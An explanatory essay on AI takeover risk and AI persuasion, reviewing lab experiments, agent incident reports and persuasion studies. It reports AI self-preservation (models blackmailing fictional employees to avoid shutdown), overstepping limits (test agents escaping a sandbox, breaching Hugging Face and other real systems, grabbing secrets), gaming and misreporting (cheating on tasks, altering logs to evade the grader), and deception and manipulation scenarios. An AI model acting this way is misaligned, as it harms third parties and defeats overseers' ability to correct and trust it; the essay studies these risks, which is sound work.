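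Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. They say humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, whereas engineers can learn from a nuclear power station that explodes and build a safer one. They concede that AI has some advantages over nuclear engineering. Developers could in principle choose how an AI thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, and AI could help with safety research. They don't expect either to help much, because nobody understands AI well enough to make those choices or to check the AI's answers. The claim about a single attempt depends on whether serious trouble starts early, while people can still stop it. AI agents have already caused a good deal of trouble, and so far people have been able to stop them.

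### A country of geniuses

Amodei asks readers to imagine that around 2027 a country appears with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or engineer. They can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He calls this the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might be hostile. If it is obedient instead, terrorists might hire its people or a dictator might own it. Even a peaceful country could put much of the world out of work. He thinks a competent official would describe it as possibly the most serious threat to national security ever.

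Comparing millions of AI copies to a country of geniuses makes the effect of large numbers easy to grasp, but it rests partly on assumptions that need to be proved. A country has interests of its own and usually some loyalty among its citizens, whereas the copies might all be working on unrelated tasks for different people. Real countries can also feed and defend themselves, while the geniuses would depend on other people for electricity and chips, at least at first. Amodei grants that they have no bodies, but replies that they could control existing robots and design new ones, and that many people already carry out instructions for someone they have never met.

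Amodei doesn't think such a country would inevitably turn on us. The usual argument that it would is that developers train AI on many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. More power, whether money, computers or access, helps with nearly all of them, so the AI learns to seek power in general. Once it is capable enough, it takes power from humans. He objects that people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. The argument assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's research suggests instead that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

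Amodei's own worry is that AI models behave strangely for many reasons, and a few of the strange behaviours may be both persistent and destructive. A model might have been trained on too many stories about machines that rebel, might conclude that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or might have a power-hungry personality. He gives no probability for any of this, and says only that the risk is real and that nobody can derive it, or rule it out, from first principles.

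That is a sensible correction to anyone who claims certainty, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI with confused motives could be as dangerous as one with clear motives. The argument from incentives also has some force even without a single fixed goal, since an agent determined only to finish today's task may still find extra access useful, and by the summer of 2026 there was evidence of this.

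### How AI agents behave in tests

In one laboratory experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. In another, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who had the power to do so. Models from other leading developers often did the same.

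Critics say that experiments like these trap the model into misbehaving. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In an experiment with real training tasks, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but left it opportunities to do so. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it must be a bad person, and became destructive in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem in a way that few people would have predicted, by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could because this would help the researchers find weaknesses in their tasks.

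The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers at Anthropic warn against reading much into the rates in their tests, because they were searching for interesting failures.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests of that kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began the catalogue for a study in February and March 2026 and has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in five a closer look might not have exposed the deception. Routine monitoring could have caught all 44. METR relied heavily on what companies chose to publish, so worse cases may exist. Its *Progress Report* (2026) on the wider study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",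 a group of agents running without human knowledge. They appeared to be far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The most common misbehaviour is cheating, in which an agent takes a forbidden or unintended shortcut to finish a task. Telling it not to cheat helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking exercises. With no warning, more than a third of the successful results involved cheating. The strictest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still achieved some of their successes by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more often. Agents that ignore such an instruction sometimes mention it in their written reasoning, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), so misunderstanding can't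 explain every case.

Agents also cheat in ordinary work, not only in hacking exercises, which may encourage rule-breaking. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 everyday scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

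The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large to be chance, and it suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Even at the best rate, 0.8 percent, a million tasks would include 8,000 cases of cheating, though most would presumably be as mundane as the deleted file.

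### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*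 (Axios, 2026).

Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, and their goal was oddly petty. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the problems, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marker worked, so that they could avoid detection. The agents also put a lot of effort into altering the records of their own actions. OpenAI later revealed that its version of the marker didn't check for answers produced without solving the problems, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

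The case supports part of the argument that Amodei doubted. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords, access and information because these might be useful to the group, which some of them called a "swarm". This was power-seeking on a small scale, and it grew out of the goal of passing a test. OpenAI also found that it had unknowingly rewarded some similar behaviour during training. But the agents showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, and the swarm did not act as a single mind. Agents got in one another's way, and some refused to take part on ethical grounds. One stopped because it thought it had no permission, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO".

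The agents also adapted. In early July OpenAI's staff repaired a system that the agents had been misusing, and the repair happened to wipe out the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another. This was more like an opponent changing its plans than a virus mutating, because the agents had read and discussed what stood in their way.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of these runs, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. The company considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's values. That seems fair for most of each run, when Claude believed it was attacking a simulation.

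The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that the system belonged to a real company, but kept attacking it. Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. As Anthropic says, three models in three different situations are too few to show a trend.

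Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, including the use of fake online identities and deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access without telling them not to use it, and it couldn't tell when they understood that their actions were real. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face.

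None of the incidents was a full loss of control. OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July, the day an alarm alerted it to them, and succeeded. But the attack on Hugging Face had peaked about a week earlier, and OpenAI hadn't known about it.

### Tools within human institutions

The best-known version of the opposing view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a tool which people can keep under control without any great scientific breakthrough. In their view, a system is dangerous because of its power rather than its intelligence, and people decide how much power to give it. They say companies already know how to limit what a program can reach, monitor it and shut it down when something goes wrong. They expect that an AI that misbehaves in small jobs will not be given important ones, and that attackers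 won't gain a lasting advantage because defenders can use AI too.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary safeguards can reduce the danger. OpenAI had left many of its usual protections off during the tests to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software around its public products can reduce the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have raised the alarm over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When Claude published harmful software on a public site, the site's security removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

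Their claim that people decide how much power an AI has looks much weaker. The agents took administrator rights at OpenAI and access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. The institutions were also slower and more careless than the argument requires. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, and when a security alarm went off on 27 June, the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had noticed anything.

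Companies sometimes release models that misbehave in small jobs. Google and xAI released models that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs, though buyers had no such figures to compare until December. An AI might also behave well in small jobs because it recognises that someone is testing it.

A superintelligence would be a harder test of the argument than these agents, which made obvious mistakes, left readable records of their reasoning and depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Limiting access and watching for failed attempts would still be worthwhile against a better planner, because it would have to make more attempts and hide them. But a safeguard that stops a clumsy agent may not stop one that has worked out how the safeguard operates. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will leave humans behind, because humans will have AI tools of their own. Their case therefore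 depends heavily on the defenders' AI being good enough and trustworthy.

Amodei doubts that good AI systems can be relied on to check bad ones. Companies train their models in similar ways, and many systems may derive from a few base models, so the good systems could have the same faults as the bad ones. This is the same problem as with the three safeguards. He adds that some technologies favour the attacker, so even a small minority of bad systems could do great harm.

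Hugging Face used AI to analyse the break-in, which it disclosed on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The model was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face had first tried leading American models, but their safety restrictions got in the way, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI had relaxed the equivalent restrictions on its agents for its test.

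## Why does it matter that an AI can persuade people?

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by attacking its computers. A more capable AI system might get much of what it wanted by talking to people instead, which no bomb or germ can do. The argument that this makes superintelligence unusually dangerous runs as follows:

1. People control most of what an AI system would need to do great harm, including money, labour, computer access and official permission.
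2. People often hand these things over because of what somebody tells them.
3. A superintelligence would be far better than any human at working out what to tell them, and it could talk to millions of people at once.
4. It could also talk to the people whose job is to detect it or stop it.

So a superintelligence with harmful aims, whether its own or its owner's, could gather the means to do damage while weakening the defences against it.

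Fraudsters persuade strangers to hand over money and passwords every day. The dispute is mostly about how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. Persuasion does harm through other people's decisions, unlike infection or an explosion. But salesmen also influence people's decisions without being as dangerous as a biological weapon, so someone can accept this difference and still doubt that persuasion could cause a catastrophe.

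Persuasion works differently from infection. Influenza infects people whether or not they believe in it. A few pathogens change their host's behaviour, as rabies does when it makes a dog bite, but rabies can't make a vet want to spread it. Doctors, officials and patients quarrel during epidemics, but a persuasive AI could start such quarrels and determine who wins them, which a virus doesn't do.

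### Kinds of influence

Suppose an AI system wants an engineer on the night shift to give it access to her company's backup servers. It could present accurate figures showing that the main servers will be full by morning. That is rational persuasion, and it leaves her free to check the figures and say no. It could deceive her by claiming that her manager has approved the request. It could manipulate her without lying, for example by learning from her emails that she is afraid of losing her job and mentioning redundancies just before it asks. Or it could threaten to show her husband her private messages.

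Deceiving an engineer is a form of manipulation, because she can't judge an AI system's request properly if she believes something false about it. A threat, however, can be entirely honest. The engineer knows what is happening and who is doing it, so she may give in, but she won't be on the system's side, and she may tell someone as soon as she feels safe. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiments was a threat, which is a fairly crude method.

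It is hard to say where honest persuasion ends. If an AI system gives someone accurate figures but leaves out that deleting some old files would solve her problem, it has misled her without saying anything a fact-checker would find false. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), Cody Rushing, who runs role-playing exercises about advanced AI, suspects that AI persuasion would often work like this, but he offers little evidence.

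### An outbreak and a campaign of manipulation

Rushing describes a hypothetical AI system that wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI tells the politician openly that the adviser is undermining them. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser is hardly ever in the office, a think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's past advice was bad, and constituents send angry emails. The AI has fabricated some of this and amplified the rest. When the politician asks it for evidence in the adviser's favor, it offers only the weakest. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician doesn't want to make that mistake again.

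Doctors noticed SARS, a lung disease that broke out in southern China in late 2002, because patients had a severe pneumonia that the usual drugs didn't cure, and because hospital staff were catching it. A politician deceived by an AI has no symptoms, because believing a well-made lie feels just like having learned something.

Laboratories in several countries identified the SARS virus within weeks of the World Health Organization's global alert in March 2003, and investigators traced many of the cases abroad to one doctor who had stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong. An investigator tracing an AI's influence in the politician's office would find half a dozen sources that seem to agree independently, and might well use the same AI to read the files. Computer logs could make this influence easier to trace than an infection, since they can record every conversation word for word. But the AI might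 tamper with them, as OpenAI's agents tried to.

Isolating patients worked well against SARS because they were most infectious when they were visibly ill. Cutting off an AI system is quicker, if its owner decides to do it and it hasn't copied itself elsewhere, but its users may object. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Those users had become attached to the model even though, as far as anyone knows, it wasn't trying to win their support.

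SARS patients wanted to get better, whereas the politician may defend the false belief against anyone who questions it. If somebody proves that the graphs are fake, though, the politician could drop the belief in an afternoon, which is faster than most drugs work. Health workers had stopped SARS by July 2003, after about 8,000 cases and 774 deaths. The politician can take the adviser back but may be unable to undo the past month's decisions, and may be slow to believe the next warning even if it is true.

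In other ways a pathogen is much harder to stop than an AI system that can only talk. It can infect people without their attention or consent, whereas someone talking to an AI can close the laptop. It needs no electricity, and nobody can switch it off. It can also spread unnoticed, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and there is still no HIV vaccine. Most importantly, a pathogen kills without human help, while an AI system that could only talk would need people to carry out every harmful step, and any of them might refuse, make a mistake or call the police.

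### Nuclear threats

Nuclear weapons, like AI that can persuade people, work through people's decisions. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and that a state uses it best by holding it in reserve. Instead of taking what it wants by force, a state can use threats to make its enemy hand something over or hold back from attacking. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have worked entirely through such threats.

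With nuclear weapons, a person has to decide whom to threaten and what to demand, and the threat fails if the other side doesn't know about it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew who was threatening whom, and they could negotiate a way out. An official who is being manipulated may not know that there is an opponent. The new element in AI is therefore limited to two things. An AI system could itself choose whom to approach and what to say, and the target might never find out.

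### The AI-box role-plays

The idea that a superintelligence would be very persuasive is much older than ChatGPT. Around 2002, people who discussed future AI often proposed keeping it in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its operators. Yudkowsky answered that a superhuman AI would persuade the operators to let it out. When people told him that nothing anyone typed could change their minds, he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

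Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Each had to talk to him in a private text chat for at least two hours, and would win $10 or $20 by keeping the AI in its box. Both let it out. Afterwards he wrote down rules for other players, and he says he had already followed the rules for the AI's side. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can be illogical and keep refusing, but has to go on talking.

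Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first, lost the next two and gave up because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Another player, Tuxedage, reported one win as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* and then two defeats in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*.

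The games are a good reason to doubt people who are certain they would never give in, because Russell and McFadzean had been confident too. The games show little else, and Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Only a handful of volunteers took part, and the first two had almost nothing to lose.

Nobody outside the games knows how he won, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in an email that people would otherwise read the transcript and decide they wouldn't have fallen for it. He is probably right, but the secrecy also means nobody can check whether his method would work on a real guard. He might, for instance, have argued that letting him out would make the public take the danger of AI more seriously, which could be a good reason to give in during a game but not in a laboratory. He says only that there was no special trick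 and that he didn't violate the spirit of the experiment.

*Levels of superpersuasion*, a sceptical essay, adds that the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not to a dangerous machine. Real prisons hold plenty of persuasive people, and very few talk their way out. But in 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, with tools that a member of staff smuggled in after they befriended her. Police killed one and caught the other within about three weeks.

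AI companies don't keep their systems sealed off from people. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) pointed out that a sealed-off superintelligence might be safe but would be useless. If researchers ask it for a cancer drug and give the drug to patients, it has already influenced the outside world. Companies now let hundreds of millions of people talk to their AI systems, so a system could try to persuade someone without first getting past a gatekeeper.

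In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI might use persuasion as part of a plan to take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that could help it do so. The others are hacking, strategy, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. In his scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares in secret, until it is ready to act openly. Manipulation would mainly give the AI time to prepare, so the manipulation itself wouldn't have to kill anyone. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, much cleverer but not really in control of it.

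### How well people resist

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to influence than most of us suppose, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. Part of his argument is that humans would have evolved to stop listening to others if listening had usually harmed our ancestors, so we must be fairly good at judging whom to trust. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* objects that people did not evolve among constant messages from competing strangers. Mercier answered in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that such surroundings mostly make people reject things that are true.

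In a podcast interview, Mercier said he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, though he added that he didn't know much about language models. He argued that the internet already holds more articles than anyone can read, so another thousand would change nothing. Even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, hardly anyone would read it, and those who did would probably have strong views already. He thinks conversation can change people's minds when they have no reason to distrust the person they're talking to. In one experiment, canvassers talked to people at home about transgender rights for 20 minutes and shifted their attitudes slightly. Mercier thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would convince far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them, but he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do this on a large scale.

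A chatbot can hold millions of such conversations at once, and people start them of their own accord, so AI may remove the obstacle that Mercier relies on. His better point is that personalised persuasion spreads less easily than a slogan. Much persuasion spreads because people pass on what convinced them, and an argument that appeals to only one listener is unlikely to convince the people they pass it on to.

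Mercier also says that people judge information by the reputation of its source. That would be poor protection against an AI that had given excellent advice for years and then told one important lie. Rushing thinks politicians will have good reasons to trust their AI, and those who don't trust it will fall behind rivals who do, so it is a mistake to picture the AI as a salesman. A commenter on Rushing's essay pointed out that politicians have always had biased advisers, and democracies have survived them. Rushing replied that a human adviser influences few decision-makers and leaves them to do most of the thinking, whereas an AI might also summarise much of what they read. The commenter answered that the problem here is deferring to a competent machine, not really persuasion. That seems right, but it strengthens the argument, because a superintelligence would then not need extraordinary charm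 to influence politicians.

An AI might need to persuade only one person to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 people have access to something dangerous, and each has a 1 percent chance of giving in to a skilled manipulator. If the AI approaches all of them, the chance that at least one gives in is over 99 percent. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, somebody is practically certain to report it. The AI would therefore have to work out in advance who is likely to give in and keep quiet, which a superintelligence might be very good at.

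### Demagogues and cults

Demagogues and cult leaders already persuade people to do terrible things, and the *Superintelligence FAQ* treats this as a reason to worry about AI. Hitler took over much of a continent with human abilities, so a superintelligence could presumably do at least as much harm. UnHerd reports that Mercier's research suggests Hitler's speeches did not win most people over. The election results partly support this, since the Nazis never got more than about 37 percent of the vote in a free national election. Hitler became chancellor in 1933 because a few conservative politicians, who thought they could control him, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. This suggests that a manipulator needs to win over only a few people, if they are the right ones.

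*Levels of superpersuasion* argues that charismatic leaders depend on their circumstances. Rasputin influenced the Tsar and Tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their son, and people he hadn't won over murdered him. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that Lenin also failed for years until a war gave him his chance. An AI could back many ambitious people at once, wait, and then concentrate on those who were getting ahead. This might work, but any of them could expose the AI.

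Shoko Asahara, the leader of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, used persuasion to get a weapon of mass destruction. He recruited trained scientists, who made the sarin for the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway. Police arrested him two months after the attack, and the cult never regained its strength. An AI system could persuade more people at once than Asahara could, because it could hold a separate conversation with every follower.

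Nobody knows how much more persuasive than Asahara an AI could be. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gave a reason to doubt this. Persuading others has long helped humans to reproduce, so evolution has probably made us good at it, while mathematical skill gave little such advantage. The best human persuaders may therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible than the best mathematicians are.

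*Levels of superpersuasion* tentatively agrees with the economist Bryan Caplan that no ten words could make him kill himself. But it still allows for an AI as persuasive as the most charismatic people in history, with a different approach for each of a great many listeners. Experiments can measure how persuasive today's systems are compared with ordinary people, but not how persuasive an AI could become.

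### Warnings from rival AI systems

If several AI systems are equally persuasive, one of them might expose another's lies. Rushing thinks this could help, but only if the second system is able to discover the lies and willing to report them. Even systems with different goals might decide to cooperate with each other. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but the company learned about the attack from an alarm, not from those agents.

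The politician would then have to decide which system to believe. Rushing expects that some people would distrust both, some would pick a favourite and some would dismiss the accusation as one of the mistakes that AI systems make. Any of these reactions might suit the manipulator, which doesn't need to be trusted if the politician has given up trying to tell which system is honest. An honest system has an advantage because it can point to things the politician can check, for example by telephoning the supposed author of the think tank's report.

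Rushing suggests placing competing systems where they can catch each other's lies. It also suggests that the copies of one system used across a government should not all share a large memory, which would help them coordinate. Governments could also keep some people who get their information without AI, though this will cost more as fewer people work that way.

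## How persuasive are AI systems now?

The best AI systems of 2026 change people's political opinions more than expert human persuaders do, at least in text conversations between strangers. Most people move only part of the way toward the position being argued for, and most of the effect wears off within months. Nearly all of this evidence comes from online experiments with paid volunteers. Evidence from everyday chatbot use is more dramatic but much harder to interpret.

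### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, volunteers rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with an AI system that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. A second group, picked at random, chats with an AI about something unrelated, because people's answers can change even when nobody argues with them. If the first group averages 62 afterwards and the second averages 52, the AI's effect is 10 points.

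An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten went from total opposition to total support. Some researchers therefore count the people who end up agreeing with the AI, or look at what people do afterwards.

Cheaper methods of measuring persuasion are less reliable. Researchers can ask people what they think of a message, but *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people may like a message better without changing their minds. Researchers can also use an AI in place of the volunteers. In the tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter, and nearly every other model persuaded it more than half the time, a result that mostly shows how easy o4-mini is to persuade.

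### Personal data and facts

Many people expected AI to persuade by using personal data to exploit each listener's weaknesses. An experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in 2025, seemed to confirm this. They had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online, either with each other or with GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Some debaters also received their opponent's age, sex, education, job and political leaning. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than the human in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without the information, GPT-4 had no clear advantage, and human debaters did no better when they had it.

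A far larger test found that personal data mattered much less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Neither putting personal information in the model's instructions nor training models on it added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

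In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model moved people 8.3 points on average when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence. Deep canvassing, a patient listening technique used in doorstep conversations, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, although Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from interaction.

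Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. The training that companies do afterwards could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would move the listener most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small free model from about 6 points to 9, level with the weaker GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same without any AI company's permission.

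The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to rely on facts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start, but that about 30 percent of the model's claims would be wrong. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects a model under pressure to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

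Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same instruction. Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Nobody has a good explanation for this, but it means that a prompt that makes one generation of models more persuasive may fail on the next.

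### Voters and adverts

Chen and colleagues also compared AI with ordinary campaigning by measuring how many more people supported a policy afterwards. After a chat with an AI, about 20 more people in every 100 supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants, compared with about 13 or 14 after a campaign video. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the video lasted at most a minute and the chats typically ran to seven exchanges. But a campaign can show a video to millions of people who wouldn't agree to debate a chatbot.

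Opinions about candidates can be harder to shift. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin, Rand and others had 2,306 Americans exchange a few messages with a chatbot. Waldron reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of the adverts researchers had tested in the two previous elections. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

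Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump years earlier, which may explain the difference. The same team also tested AI persuasion in a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people have lifelong loyalties, and found an effect of more than 10 points (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The volunteers in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*), so the effect didn't depend on hiding that aim.

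Suppose a campaign got a million American voters to have such a conversation. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one American in 25 reported a different voting intention afterwards, which would be 40,000 of the million. Roughly a third of the effect on opinions remained after a month. If the change in voting intentions fades at the same rate, about 13,000 people would still plan to vote differently (1,000,000 × 1/25 × 1/3). For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

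The hard part of persuading a million people is finding them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting their attention, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics, and opposing parties can use chatbots too. The estimate predates the models of late 2025 and 2026.

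### Against people paid to persuade

For years, studies disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled their results, attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context, such as the topic. Many of the studies also compared AI with ordinary volunteers who had little reason to try hard. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues said in their summary only that AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing in experiments.

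*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which volunteers took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the recommended answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a human.

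The quiz is also one of the few direct measurements of how well AI can manipulate people by deceiving them. Accuracy was 70 percent among people who took the quiz alone, 62 percent on questions where a human tried to mislead the participant, and 55 percent where Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans, but it was also better at misleading people than humans were.

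The quiz takers learned from experience. Claude's lead of about 13 points on the first question shrank by about a point with each further question. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6 percent. Seeing through a human persuader made almost no difference to how often they followed that person's advice later. This is encouraging, but an AI that lies half the time is easy to catch, and we can't tell from the experiment how soon people would notice an adviser that lied once a year.

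The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. In its three experiments on opinions, online volunteers discussed British policies with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The best human persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
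|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
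| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 275 people in the first two experiments, none did better than the AI's average. Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

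The AI won mainly because it was fast. It sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to send 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims very closely predicted how persuasive they were. Whether the claims were true mattered less, and listeners who heard a larger share of false ones were scarcely more likely to think the other side had made things up.

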